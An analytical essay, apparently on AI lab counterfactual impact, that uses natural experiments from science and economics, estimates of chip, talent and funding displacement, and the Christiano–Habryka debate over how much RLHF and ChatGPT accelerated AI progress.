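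If the chance of someone else making the discovery were 2–3% a year, the expected wait would be several decades, compared with one year in the earlier example of five rival labs. In AI, people could see in advance that sparse attention would be valuable, and two labs had versions of it at the same time. The transformer's value was harder to foresee because much of it appears only at large scale.

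AI labs would probably rediscover an idea sooner than Clancy's rates suggest, because the rates assume a constant chance each year, while the number of AI researchers and chips is growing quickly. But only a few labs can test an idea at the frontier, which could slow rediscovery.

Wars provide a different kind of evidence because they have cut whole communities of scientists off from each other. During the First World War, the share of citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew steadily less alike, so the two communities were not simply making the same discoveries separately. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed some subjects that Americans had barely explored. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet colleague helped.

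If Chinese and American AI labs lost access to each other's work, their research might diverge, as Soviet and American mathematics did. But the labs would have more reason than mathematicians to converge on the same methods, because they would still be competing on similar tests for similar customers. Even if their research did diverge, it might not slow much. When the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians gained access to decades of unfamiliar results, but Clancy notes that neither their total number of papers nor the citations to those papers changed much.

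### Scooped projects

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to find races in which the losing team had already finished and deposited its structure of the same protein, or a very similar one, before the winner's became public. They found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data.

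In March 2013, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team in Leiden deposited a nearly identical structure a week later. The Irvine structure became public on 19 June and the Leiden one on 21 August. Without the Irvine team, other biologists would have waited about nine weeks longer for the structure. In most races like this, the delay can't be much more than six months, because the losing team's structure is already in the archive and awaiting release.

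The 5% figure understates replaceability because it counts only rivals who had finished. A team a year behind would also have replaced the winner eventually. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped after depositing, and they tended to add more structures or more analysis of what the protein does. A reader of their final papers might not realise that they had been close to the winner's result.

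Scientists also overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a team was to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. Their average answer was 27%, but the rate in the data was about 3%. AI researchers may make the same mistake, as OpenAI reportedly did with reasoning models.

Competition can also speed up the winner. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams working on the most contested proteins deposited their structures two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins, but produced significantly lower-quality work. Removing a rival might therefore delay a result even if the rival would have lost. However, contested proteins may differ from the others in ways that also affect speed.

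The closest equivalent question in AI is how soon a second lab would have produced the same result. This is unusually easy to answer for proteins, because each has one correct structure and a computer can measure how similar two proteins are. It is harder for AI methods, because two methods can do the same job by different means, as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's versions of sparse attention do. An analyst must then judge whether one would have been an adequate substitute for the other. AI labs also have no shared archive that shows when they finished work they haven't published.

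### The death of a leading scientist

Two studies of the deaths of eminent life scientists seem to give opposite answers about how much a field depends on its leaders. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the dead scientists' coauthors. They began with 248 scientists who died at 67 or younger while still active in research, then excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had 5,267 coauthors in American medical schools. For nearly all of these coauthors, they found a similar scientist whose own eminent coauthor was still alive.

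After a scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by 5–8% relative to a comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and output never recovered. Coauthors who had worked on topics close to the dead scientist's lost the most. Those whose dead coauthor had connections to grant committees did no worse than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or introductions.

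*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 leading scientists had been active before they died with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields, but everyone else published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by about 5%, though this increase could be due to chance.

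The newcomers' papers were also unusually influential. The number among the most cited 1% for their year rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different literature. There was little sign that the dead scientists had used their control of grants or journals to keep others out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on that person's own subject.

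The results are compatible because one study measures what happened to colleagues and the other measures what happened to the field. An estimate of net acceleration needs the field-level measurement. Interviews with people who worked closely with a lab could make the lab look indispensable, even if others were ready to take its place.

The second study still doesn't show that the subfields progressed faster after the deaths. Its totals exclude the dead scientists' own papers, both before and after their deaths, so they don't reflect the work lost when those scientists died. The newcomers also left other work to enter the subfields, and their old fields may have slowed down as a result.

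The comparison is a weak guide to whether other approaches to AI would flourish if a dominant lab disappeared. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", such as particle physics, where the cost of equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Frontier AI has a similar barrier, because a newcomer needs a very large number of chips, whereas a biologist can move into a neighbouring subfield with an ordinary grant.

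AI researchers who resign from a lab usually take their knowledge to a competitor or a new company, so the field loses much less than it would if they died. The lab may lose just as much either way, which is one reason managers' accounts of a damaging departure are poor evidence about the whole field.

### Opening up Bell's patents

In 1956 the American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and more than half of the company's patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

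Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Over the next five years these citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in all. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, established companies. Bell built less on its own patents afterwards, but not by enough to cancel the gain. In the published version (2020), the researchers compare Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and describe the increase as lasting.

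None of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies continued to buy their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so other manufacturers had no customers and little use for the free patents.

Forcing an AI lab to share its methods might produce a similar pattern. Companies that use AI in other industries could benefit quickly, while would-be competitors at the frontier would still lack the chips to use the methods fully. But Bell's patents were already public, so the settlement gave other companies permission to use inventions they could already read about. An AI lab's unpublished methods would be new information to its rivals, which could make the effect larger.

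Evidence from the transistor suggests that teaching matters too. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that use of the transistor spread sharply after 1952, when Bell's parent company, AT&T, began to license the patents and held symposia to explain the technology to other inventors. A later cut in licence prices did not increase use further.

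### Publishing sooner

Most natural experiments on access to knowledge measure the amount of research that builds on an invention, but a change in American patent law makes it possible to measure how soon that research follows. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. Since 2000, it has published most of them 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) studies a million patents from the three years before the change and the three years after. The average time before later patents cited an invention fell by 12–20%. At that rate, a first citation that would have taken three years would come four to seven months sooner.

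A lab that publishes its method sooner might speed up its rivals' next steps in a similar way. But a patent application describes an invention fairly completely, and its owner can still charge others for using the invention. An AI lab gives up more by publishing a method, so it may publish only what its rivals are about to discover anyway, which the patent law did not allow most inventors to do.

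Earlier publication also stops some duplicate work. A study of the same legal change, cited by Clancy, found that inventors filed 5–15% fewer patent applications that conflicted with someone else's pending one. But this also hides how replaceable a lab's work was. Once the lab has published, rivals drop their own versions, and years later it can look as if nobody else had been working on the idea.

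### Celera and the human genome

The race to sequence the human genome shows how a newcomer can speed up research in one way and slow it down in another. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome within three years. The public project then brought its target date forward to 2003, and met it. Many observers credit Celera's entry for the change.

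The public human genome project finished in 2003, two years earlier than an old plan had projected, but competition may not account for the whole difference. The project might have finished before 2005 anyway, for example because sequencing was getting cheaper. There was only one public human genome project, so there is no comparison group to test this.

The effect of Celera's secrecy is easier to measure because the secrecy varied from gene to gene. When Celera published its draft of the human genome in 2001, it controlled the commercial use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence for any product. Each gene became free for anyone to use once the public project sequenced it, and all of them were free by 2003.

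In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared 1,682 Celera genes with the other genes in the genome. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, since the public project could have sequenced the promising ones first. Williams therefore checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it. She also compared Celera genes that became free early with those that became free late. The timing seemed to depend little on how valuable anyone expected the genes to be. She estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Celera's control lasted two years at most,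 but the affected genes had still not caught up by 2009.

These figures don't measure Celera's net effect on genetics. Williams takes the company's entry as given and asks what would have happened if its genes had been free from the start. If Celera led to the whole genome being sequenced even one year sooner, that could easily outweigh a few years of slower research on 6% of the genes.

An AI lab that keeps its methods secret may likewise hold back follow-up work while pushing its rivals to move faster. A study of the secrecy alone would miss the effect on rivals. Celera's case differs in two ways. Everyone knew that Celera's control would end by 2003, so a company could wait, whereas nobody knows when an AI lab's secret will come out. Celera's main rival was also a public project that had to post its data within 24 hours, while a rival AI lab that speeds up in response may keep its results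 secret too.

Estimates of the effect vary across other studies of access to knowledge. Williams cites research on genetically engineered mice in which citations rose by 20–40% after the chemical company DuPont's restrictions ended. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 50% rise after courts struck down disputed patents, but they also cite a study, co-written by Williams, that found gene patents had no effect on later research. Disputed patents are likely to be the ones that obstruct others the most, so the 50% figure probably doesn't apply to inventions in general. These settings are very different, so an estimate for AI based on any one of these percentages would depend on which setting was chosen.

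### Spillovers between firms

A company's research helps other companies by giving them ideas and hurts them by taking away their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, distinguished these effects by separately measuring how similar American firms were in the technologies they patented and in the products they sold. When two firms use the same technology to serve different markets, one firm's research should help the other without taking its customers.

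Firms working on similar technology might all increase their research because a promising opportunity has appeared, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues addressed this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons largely unrelated to its prospects. They found that other firms gained more from a firm's research than they lost in business to it, and that the total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm itself.

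This resembles the question of how much an AI lab's spending helps the rest of the field. A high return to society is consistent with a large effect on timelines but doesn't establish one, because the study measures economic value, not dates. Its method would also struggle with frontier AI labs, which use similar technology and sell to many of the same customers. Because their similarity in technology differs so little from their similarity in customers, researchers couldn't tell from the data whether a rival gained from a lab's ideas or suffered from its competition.

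### What a study of an AI lab would need

A comparable study of an AI lab would start with an interruption unrelated to the lab's progress, such as a fire at a data centre or the sudden death of a research leader.

The study would also need many cases. Azoulay and colleagues studied hundreds of deaths and Williams studied more than a thousand genes, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and each influences all the others. Williams compared genes within one genome, and an AI study could similarly compare research topics within one field. If an accident stopped a lab's work on long texts but not its work on mathematics, researchers could check whether other labs' progress on long texts slowed relative to their progress on mathematics. This would measure only the lab's effect on one topic relative to the other, so it would miss anything that affected both, such as extra investment in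 the whole field.

To convert the result into months, the researchers would need to know when rivals had privately reached the same point. Labs could deposit dated descriptions of their results with a trusted outsider who kept them sealed for a few years, much as structural biologists do for a few months. Without this record, the researchers would have to rely on release dates, which also reflect commercial decisions.

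Natural experiments are harder to use when a field is growing fast. In the life sciences, the effect of losing a coauthor took three or four years to show up clearly. If the inputs to AI research grow 2.5-fold a year, they will be about 39 times as large after four years, and the effect of one interruption could be impossible to find among the other changes.

Some recent work provides part of what such a study requires. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran controlled comparisons, but they tested the effect of removing methods from small models, not of removing a lab from the field. Ding lists the labs that adopted sparse attention in 2026. Because they adopted it in different months, a researcher could run a difference-in-differences study, comparing each adopter's progress with that of labs that had not yet switched. The results would be suggestive at best, because there were only four adopters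 and each chose when to switch. The study would also estimate only how the method affected the labs that used it, not how soon they would have had something similar without DeepSeek.

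## Whether a lab adds money, chips and researchers or only moves them

Chance events rarely remove one AI lab's influence, but much of what a lab consumes is on record. Companies report their spending, and analysts estimate how many chips each lab uses. People who argue that a lab speeds up the field often point to these totals.

A lab that spends $10 billion a year on research may add less than that to the field, because other organisations might otherwise have used the same staff and chips. The spending speeds up the field only if it increases the total supply of researchers and chips, or if the lab gets more out of the same people and chips than someone else would have.

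### A hundred new researchers

Suppose a lab hires 100 researchers: 50 from rival labs, 30 from universities and 20 from outside AI, such as physicists. A year's work by a researcher at a frontier lab counts as one unit. An AI researcher at a university, who has far fewer chips, might contribute 0.4 units a year, and someone outside AI none. The 50 recruits from rivals then add nothing to the field, because they were already contributing one unit each. The university recruits add 0.6 each, or 18 in all, and the recruits from outside AI add 20. The field gains 38 units a year, although the lab gains 100.

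The rivals now have 50 vacancies. If they fill half of them with people from outside AI who do equally good work, the field gains another 25 units.

| Recruits from rivals, universities and outside AI | Net addition if rivals leave the vacancies open | Net addition if rivals fill half from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 15 and 5 | 14 | 54 |
| 50, 30 and 20 | 38 | 63 |
| 20, 30 and 50 | 68 | 78 |

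If rivals filled every vacancy from outside AI, poaching a researcher would add as much to the field as training a new one. This is more plausible over several years than over one, because a newcomer needs time to become as useful as the person who left.

If the field has the equivalent of 5,000 frontier researchers and its research inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier model, losing 100 researchers would delay a milestone by at most eight days, and losing 38 would delay it by at most three.

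The lab may also use its recruits better or worse than their old employers did. If the 50 people from rivals get 20% more done because they have more chips, the field gains 10 units. But if each move means three months of lost work, the field loses 12.5 units in the first year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay.

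### Whose chips a lab takes

In the short run, the world has a fixed number of AI chips, so a lab can get more only if someone else has fewer. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its rival xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal gave Anthropic much more computing power without adding to the field's total, so it sped up the field's research only if Anthropic does more with the chips than xAI would have.

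Most purchases are harder to trace. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines by the maximum number of simple operations a chip can perform per second. The last column assumes that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide, which is Epoch AI's reference case.

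| Lab, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

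The five labs together used about 38% of the total, assuming chips took three months to install. If installation took six months, only 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the labs' share would have been about half. The rest served smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that select what appears in social media feeds. A lab that outbids one of these users for chips increases the number used for frontier research but not the world's total.

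Rising prices are a sign that such displacement is happening. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A university or start-up with a fixed budget could therefore rent about 23% less chip time.

How much a purchase displaces other purchases depends on how strongly buyers and manufacturers respond to price. Economists measure this with *elasticities*, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If the elasticity of supply is s and that of demand is d, an extra order raises production by a fraction s/(s + d) of its size, and other buyers give up the rest.

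A chip order can mostly displace other buyers at first but mostly add new supply once manufacturers have time to expand. For example, a lab might order 100,000 chips when the elasticity of demand, d, is 0.8. If manufacturers can barely expand this year and the elasticity of supply, s, is 0.2, they make 20,000 additional chips and other buyers give up 80,000. If half of those 80,000 would have gone to rival frontier labs, frontier AI as a whole gains 60,000. If manufacturers have several years to build factories, s might be 3.2. They would then make 80,000 additional chips and other buyers would give up 20,000. If half of those would again have gone to rival frontier labs, frontier AI would gain 90,000. These elasticities are only illustrative.

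The supply of AI chips has grown quickly. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which helps to make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

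The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have increased their spending to match. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. But Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so even a very rich buyer can't always get chips on schedule.

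It is hard to say how much of this construction any one lab caused. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI, or just under 5% of what the four companies invested. The comparison is rough because most of Anthropic's spending is rent, and a long rental contract can justify building much more than one quarter's rent would pay for. But the cloud companies also build for their own products and other customers. Without Anthropic's contracts, they would probably have built somewhat less and found other tenants for much of the rest.

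Leading labs may increasingly take chips from each other. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the total and kept growing at these rates, they would have about 80% within five years. They could then no longer expand mainly by taking chips from social media feeds and smaller developers, and would have to take them from each other or pay for new production.

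New chip production may not keep up with demand. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows annual investment by the largest cloud companies rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026. Forecasters expect it to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely grow until 2030. If investment levels off, chips would still improve and the total stock would still grow, but a lab that wanted a larger share of new chips would have to take it from other buyers.

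More chips also don't produce proportionally more research. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no computation to develop, though the computation used to develop the others rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had in 2025. Extra chips probably matter more for the failed experiments and large-scale tests that the catalogue omits.

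### Where the money would have gone

Investors in an AI lab might otherwise have funded another AI lab, a different technology, or nothing new. When one investment replaces another, economists say it *crowds out* the other. If a lab raises $10 billion and $4 billion of it would have gone to rival labs, the field's funding rises by $6 billion.

Even that $6 billion may add very little to the field at first. In the extreme case where the supply of chips is fixed and labs spend all their money on them, a 30% increase in the field's funding raises the price of chips by 30%. The lab with the new money gets more chips and its rivals get fewer, but the total stays the same.

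Analysts can also easily count the same money twice, because AI companies invest in one another and buy one another's services. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on renting the cloud company's chips, the records show $5 billion of funding and $5 billion of sales, but the field has gained at most $5 billion worth of computing.

Economists do not seem to have measured how much investment in one AI lab crowds out investment in others, but the cloud companies' accounts give an indirect clue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that in the third quarter, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything.

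As long as these companies could pay for data centres out of their own earnings, they would often otherwise have kept the cash or returned it to shareholders. Little of it would have gone to a rival lab, so most of the spending probably added to the total invested in AI. Once their spending exceeds their cash flow, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. If they borrow or sell shares, they compete for money with everyone else seeking it, including smaller AI companies, and crowding out becomes more likely.

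Labs also increasingly fund themselves from sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Some of its customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google, so their spending only moved between labs. Others might have bought no AI at all, in which case their spending added money to the field. The split matters a great deal for a company of this size, but it can't be worked out from revenue figures alone.

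A shortage of chips makes the answer even less clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing only three- to fourfold. If rivals are already selling everything their chips can produce, they couldn't serve Anthropic's customers without taking over Anthropic's chips. But they could charge more and spend the extra revenue on expansion.

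A successful lab can also draw money to its rivals, as happened after ChatGPT. This is the opposite of crowding out, and the lab's own budget does not include that money.

### Moves between labs

Many of the best-known hires of 2026 moved people within frontier AI. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, reportedly returned to OpenAI. Axios describes frontier AI as a single connected ecosystem whose companies hire from the same small pool. Moves like these don't add to the number of people working on frontier AI, though they may change what those people work on.

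Meta's 2025 hiring drive also seems at first to have only moved researchers between labs. The company offered top researchers enormous pay and hired the chief executive of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

But Zuckerberg also promised the new team as much computing power as any lab in the industry. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta used about half its AI chips for frontier AI and half for recommending posts and advertisements. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Moving a tenth of those from recommendations to frontier AI would add 230,000, more than a third of xAI's fleet. The hiring drive may therefore have added few researchers to the frontier but a lot of chips. It is unclear how much the hiring contributed, because Meta might have moved the chips anyway once it decided to make frontier AI a priority.

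Total staff numbers are a poor guide to how many researchers a lab employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open positions in March 2026, and sales and related work made up 31%. At OpenAI the figures were 7% and 28%. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were about 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research. A salesperson can still speed up research by bringing in money for chips, but an estimate that already counts the revenue shouldn't count the salesperson as well.

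Job postings also don't show where recruits come from, which the 100-researcher example depends on. Nor do they show how many people are hired, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could show how long research positions stay open. Combining this archive with the career histories of the people who fill those positions would allow a rough version of the calculation with real numbers.

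When researchers change employers, they take their knowledge with them, but the old employer keeps most of it in its code and in what their former colleagues know. So a move can speed up the field even if the total number of researchers stays the same. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation statement appears in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Even without copying any documents, someone with that experience can tell a new team which approaches have already failed.

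Companies think this knowledge is valuable. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. If that is true, a company can gain knowledge from people it never hires.

How a researcher's move affects timelines depends on its direction. A researcher who goes from the leading lab to a follower helps the follower catch up but may not advance the frontier at all, while one who brings the leader a missing idea can advance the frontier immediately. A group that leaves to start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, spreads what it knows and also creates new jobs.

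### If someone refuses the job

Many people in AI believe that refusing a job at a frontier lab makes no difference, because the lab will hire the next candidate. 80,000 Hours once promoted a general version of this argument. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves far fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have performed most of those operations.

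In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours kept the principle but withdrew many of the conclusions it had drawn from it, and apologised for having presented the idea too simply. It had previously used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Replaceability makes a person's effect smaller than it looks, but not necessarily close to zero. If the top candidate turns down a job, the employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and the next candidate is probably not as good. Whoever takes the job instead also has to leave or turn down another one.

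Suppose a researcher rejects an offer from a frontier lab and leaves AI. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the lab leaves the position empty for a year, and a 70% chance it hires someone who gets 80% as much done. On average, the lab loses 44% of the work the researcher would have done that year (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

The field can lose more than the lab does. If half of the replacements come from rival labs that don't fill the vacancies, only the other half add to the field's work, and the field recovers 28% of what it lost. If the departing researcher had instead taken a newly created position at a rival, the field would have lost nothing.

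Frontier labs have an advantage in replacing people because they pay extremely well and offer computing power that few other employers can match. For many positions, the second-best applicant is probably nearly as good as the best. Some researchers also worry that they will become easier to replace, and so lose bargaining power, as AI systems take over more of their work.

The large offers companies make to the most sought-after researchers suggest that these people are hard to replace. A company has no reason to offer someone a fortune if the next candidate would do almost as well for an ordinary salary. But the size of the offer overstates the researcher's value to the field, because the company is paying partly for an advantage over its rivals, which it gains in part by taking the researcher away from them.

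Researchers are also harder to replace when many leave together. A lab that loses one researcher can hire the next candidate on its list, but 200 resignations might exhaust the list. The argument that someone else would do the job anyway can therefore be roughly right for each person and still be wrong for a group. This matters for Bengio's appeal, which addressed a whole community of researchers. Bengio admits that for years he believed whatever let him keep doing work he loved. The belief that someone else would do the job is convenient in the same way, which is a reason to check it against evidence, such as how long positions stay open, but doesn't make it false.

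### Halving the field's inputs

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. For computing, this meant costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold fall would have been tenfold.

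Respondents thought that the slower fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But they considered all five inputs important, and the differences between them were modest. Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

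Individual answers varied widely. Far more people than expected answered 0%, meaning the loss would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning there would have been no progress. Grace and colleagues suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question.

These answers are strange under Jones's equation, in which halving research input immediately reduces the speed of progress by 29% if λ is 0.5 and by 50% if λ is 1. An answer of 0% implies that extra researchers never help, and no value of λ gives 100%. Some respondents may have thought the question asked what share of progress depended on the input at all, in which case 100% would be a sensible answer for computing or funding.

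The answers for the five inputs can't be added together, because funding pays for researchers, data and computing time. The question also assumed that half of an input disappeared worldwide for ten years and that nobody could replace it. A single lab supplies much less than half of any of these inputs, and its rivals would take over some of its staff and chips.

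## Expert estimates of the effect of RLHF, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the effect of halving an input worldwide. Other experts have tried to estimate the effect of much smaller things, such as one researcher's work or one product's release. The most detailed public attempt is an argument from early 2023 about RLHF, a training method, and ChatGPT, the product that made it famous.

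Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People rate or compare a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He hoped that more ambitious ways of making AI safe could build on it. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the work had done more harm than good by making AI more useful and profitable and so hastening dangerous capabilities. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) responded to these critics about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

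### A few days

In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called these wild guesses and thought one could argue for higher or lower figures.

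He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. If he was near the bottom of that hundred and their effects can be added together, they sped up progress by at least 30% in total. That is a lot for so few people, but it is possible because a handful of labs did most of the early work on large language models.

Christiano's figure was so small partly because he thought RLHF contributed little to AI companies' revenue at the time. Imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and developers could fix obvious problems with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have commercial reasons to develop it themselves, with or without the earlier work.

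He also expects safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up AI, and returns diminish when many people work on a field at once (the effect λ represents in Jones's equation). He thought overhang would cancel much of any delay gained by avoiding RLHF.

Starting early on RLHF may also have achieved less than Christiano hoped. Most of the techniques meant to build on it didn't work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected some of them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He considers this the most convincing argument that the early work had little effect, because researchers could have waited until others developed RLHF anyway.

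Christiano's estimate is hard to check because he doesn't specify what would have replaced him. Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on Gopher at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with similar interests. In 2018 he started the larger team that applied RLHF to language models. If Christiano had never joined, Irving might have done much of the same work a little later. Christiano was also defending himself against the charge of having done harm, which is a reason to look for estimates from his critics.

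### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

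He also argued that nobody else had been about to do the same, because no other lab focused on capabilities had built the systems needed for RLHF except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3's publication, which makes his point stronger.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it very easy to try, and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

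Comparing two earlier OpenAI models gives some evidence of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter who used the models most days agreed that the bigger step had come earlier, with text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT clearly better within a day of its release. OpenAI may have changed other things between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so comparing them doesn't isolate RLHF.

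Christiano then asked how much money the world invested in AI and how much that amount varied. Habryka answered with a rough calculation for 2023.

| Step in Habryka's calculation | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment, including spending inside large companies | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years, at 50% of the total | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Half of that variation, which he attributed to successful products and related events | $50 billion | $125 billion |
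| $10 billion as a share of the product-related variation | 20% | 8% |
| $10 billion as a share of total investment | 5% | 2% |

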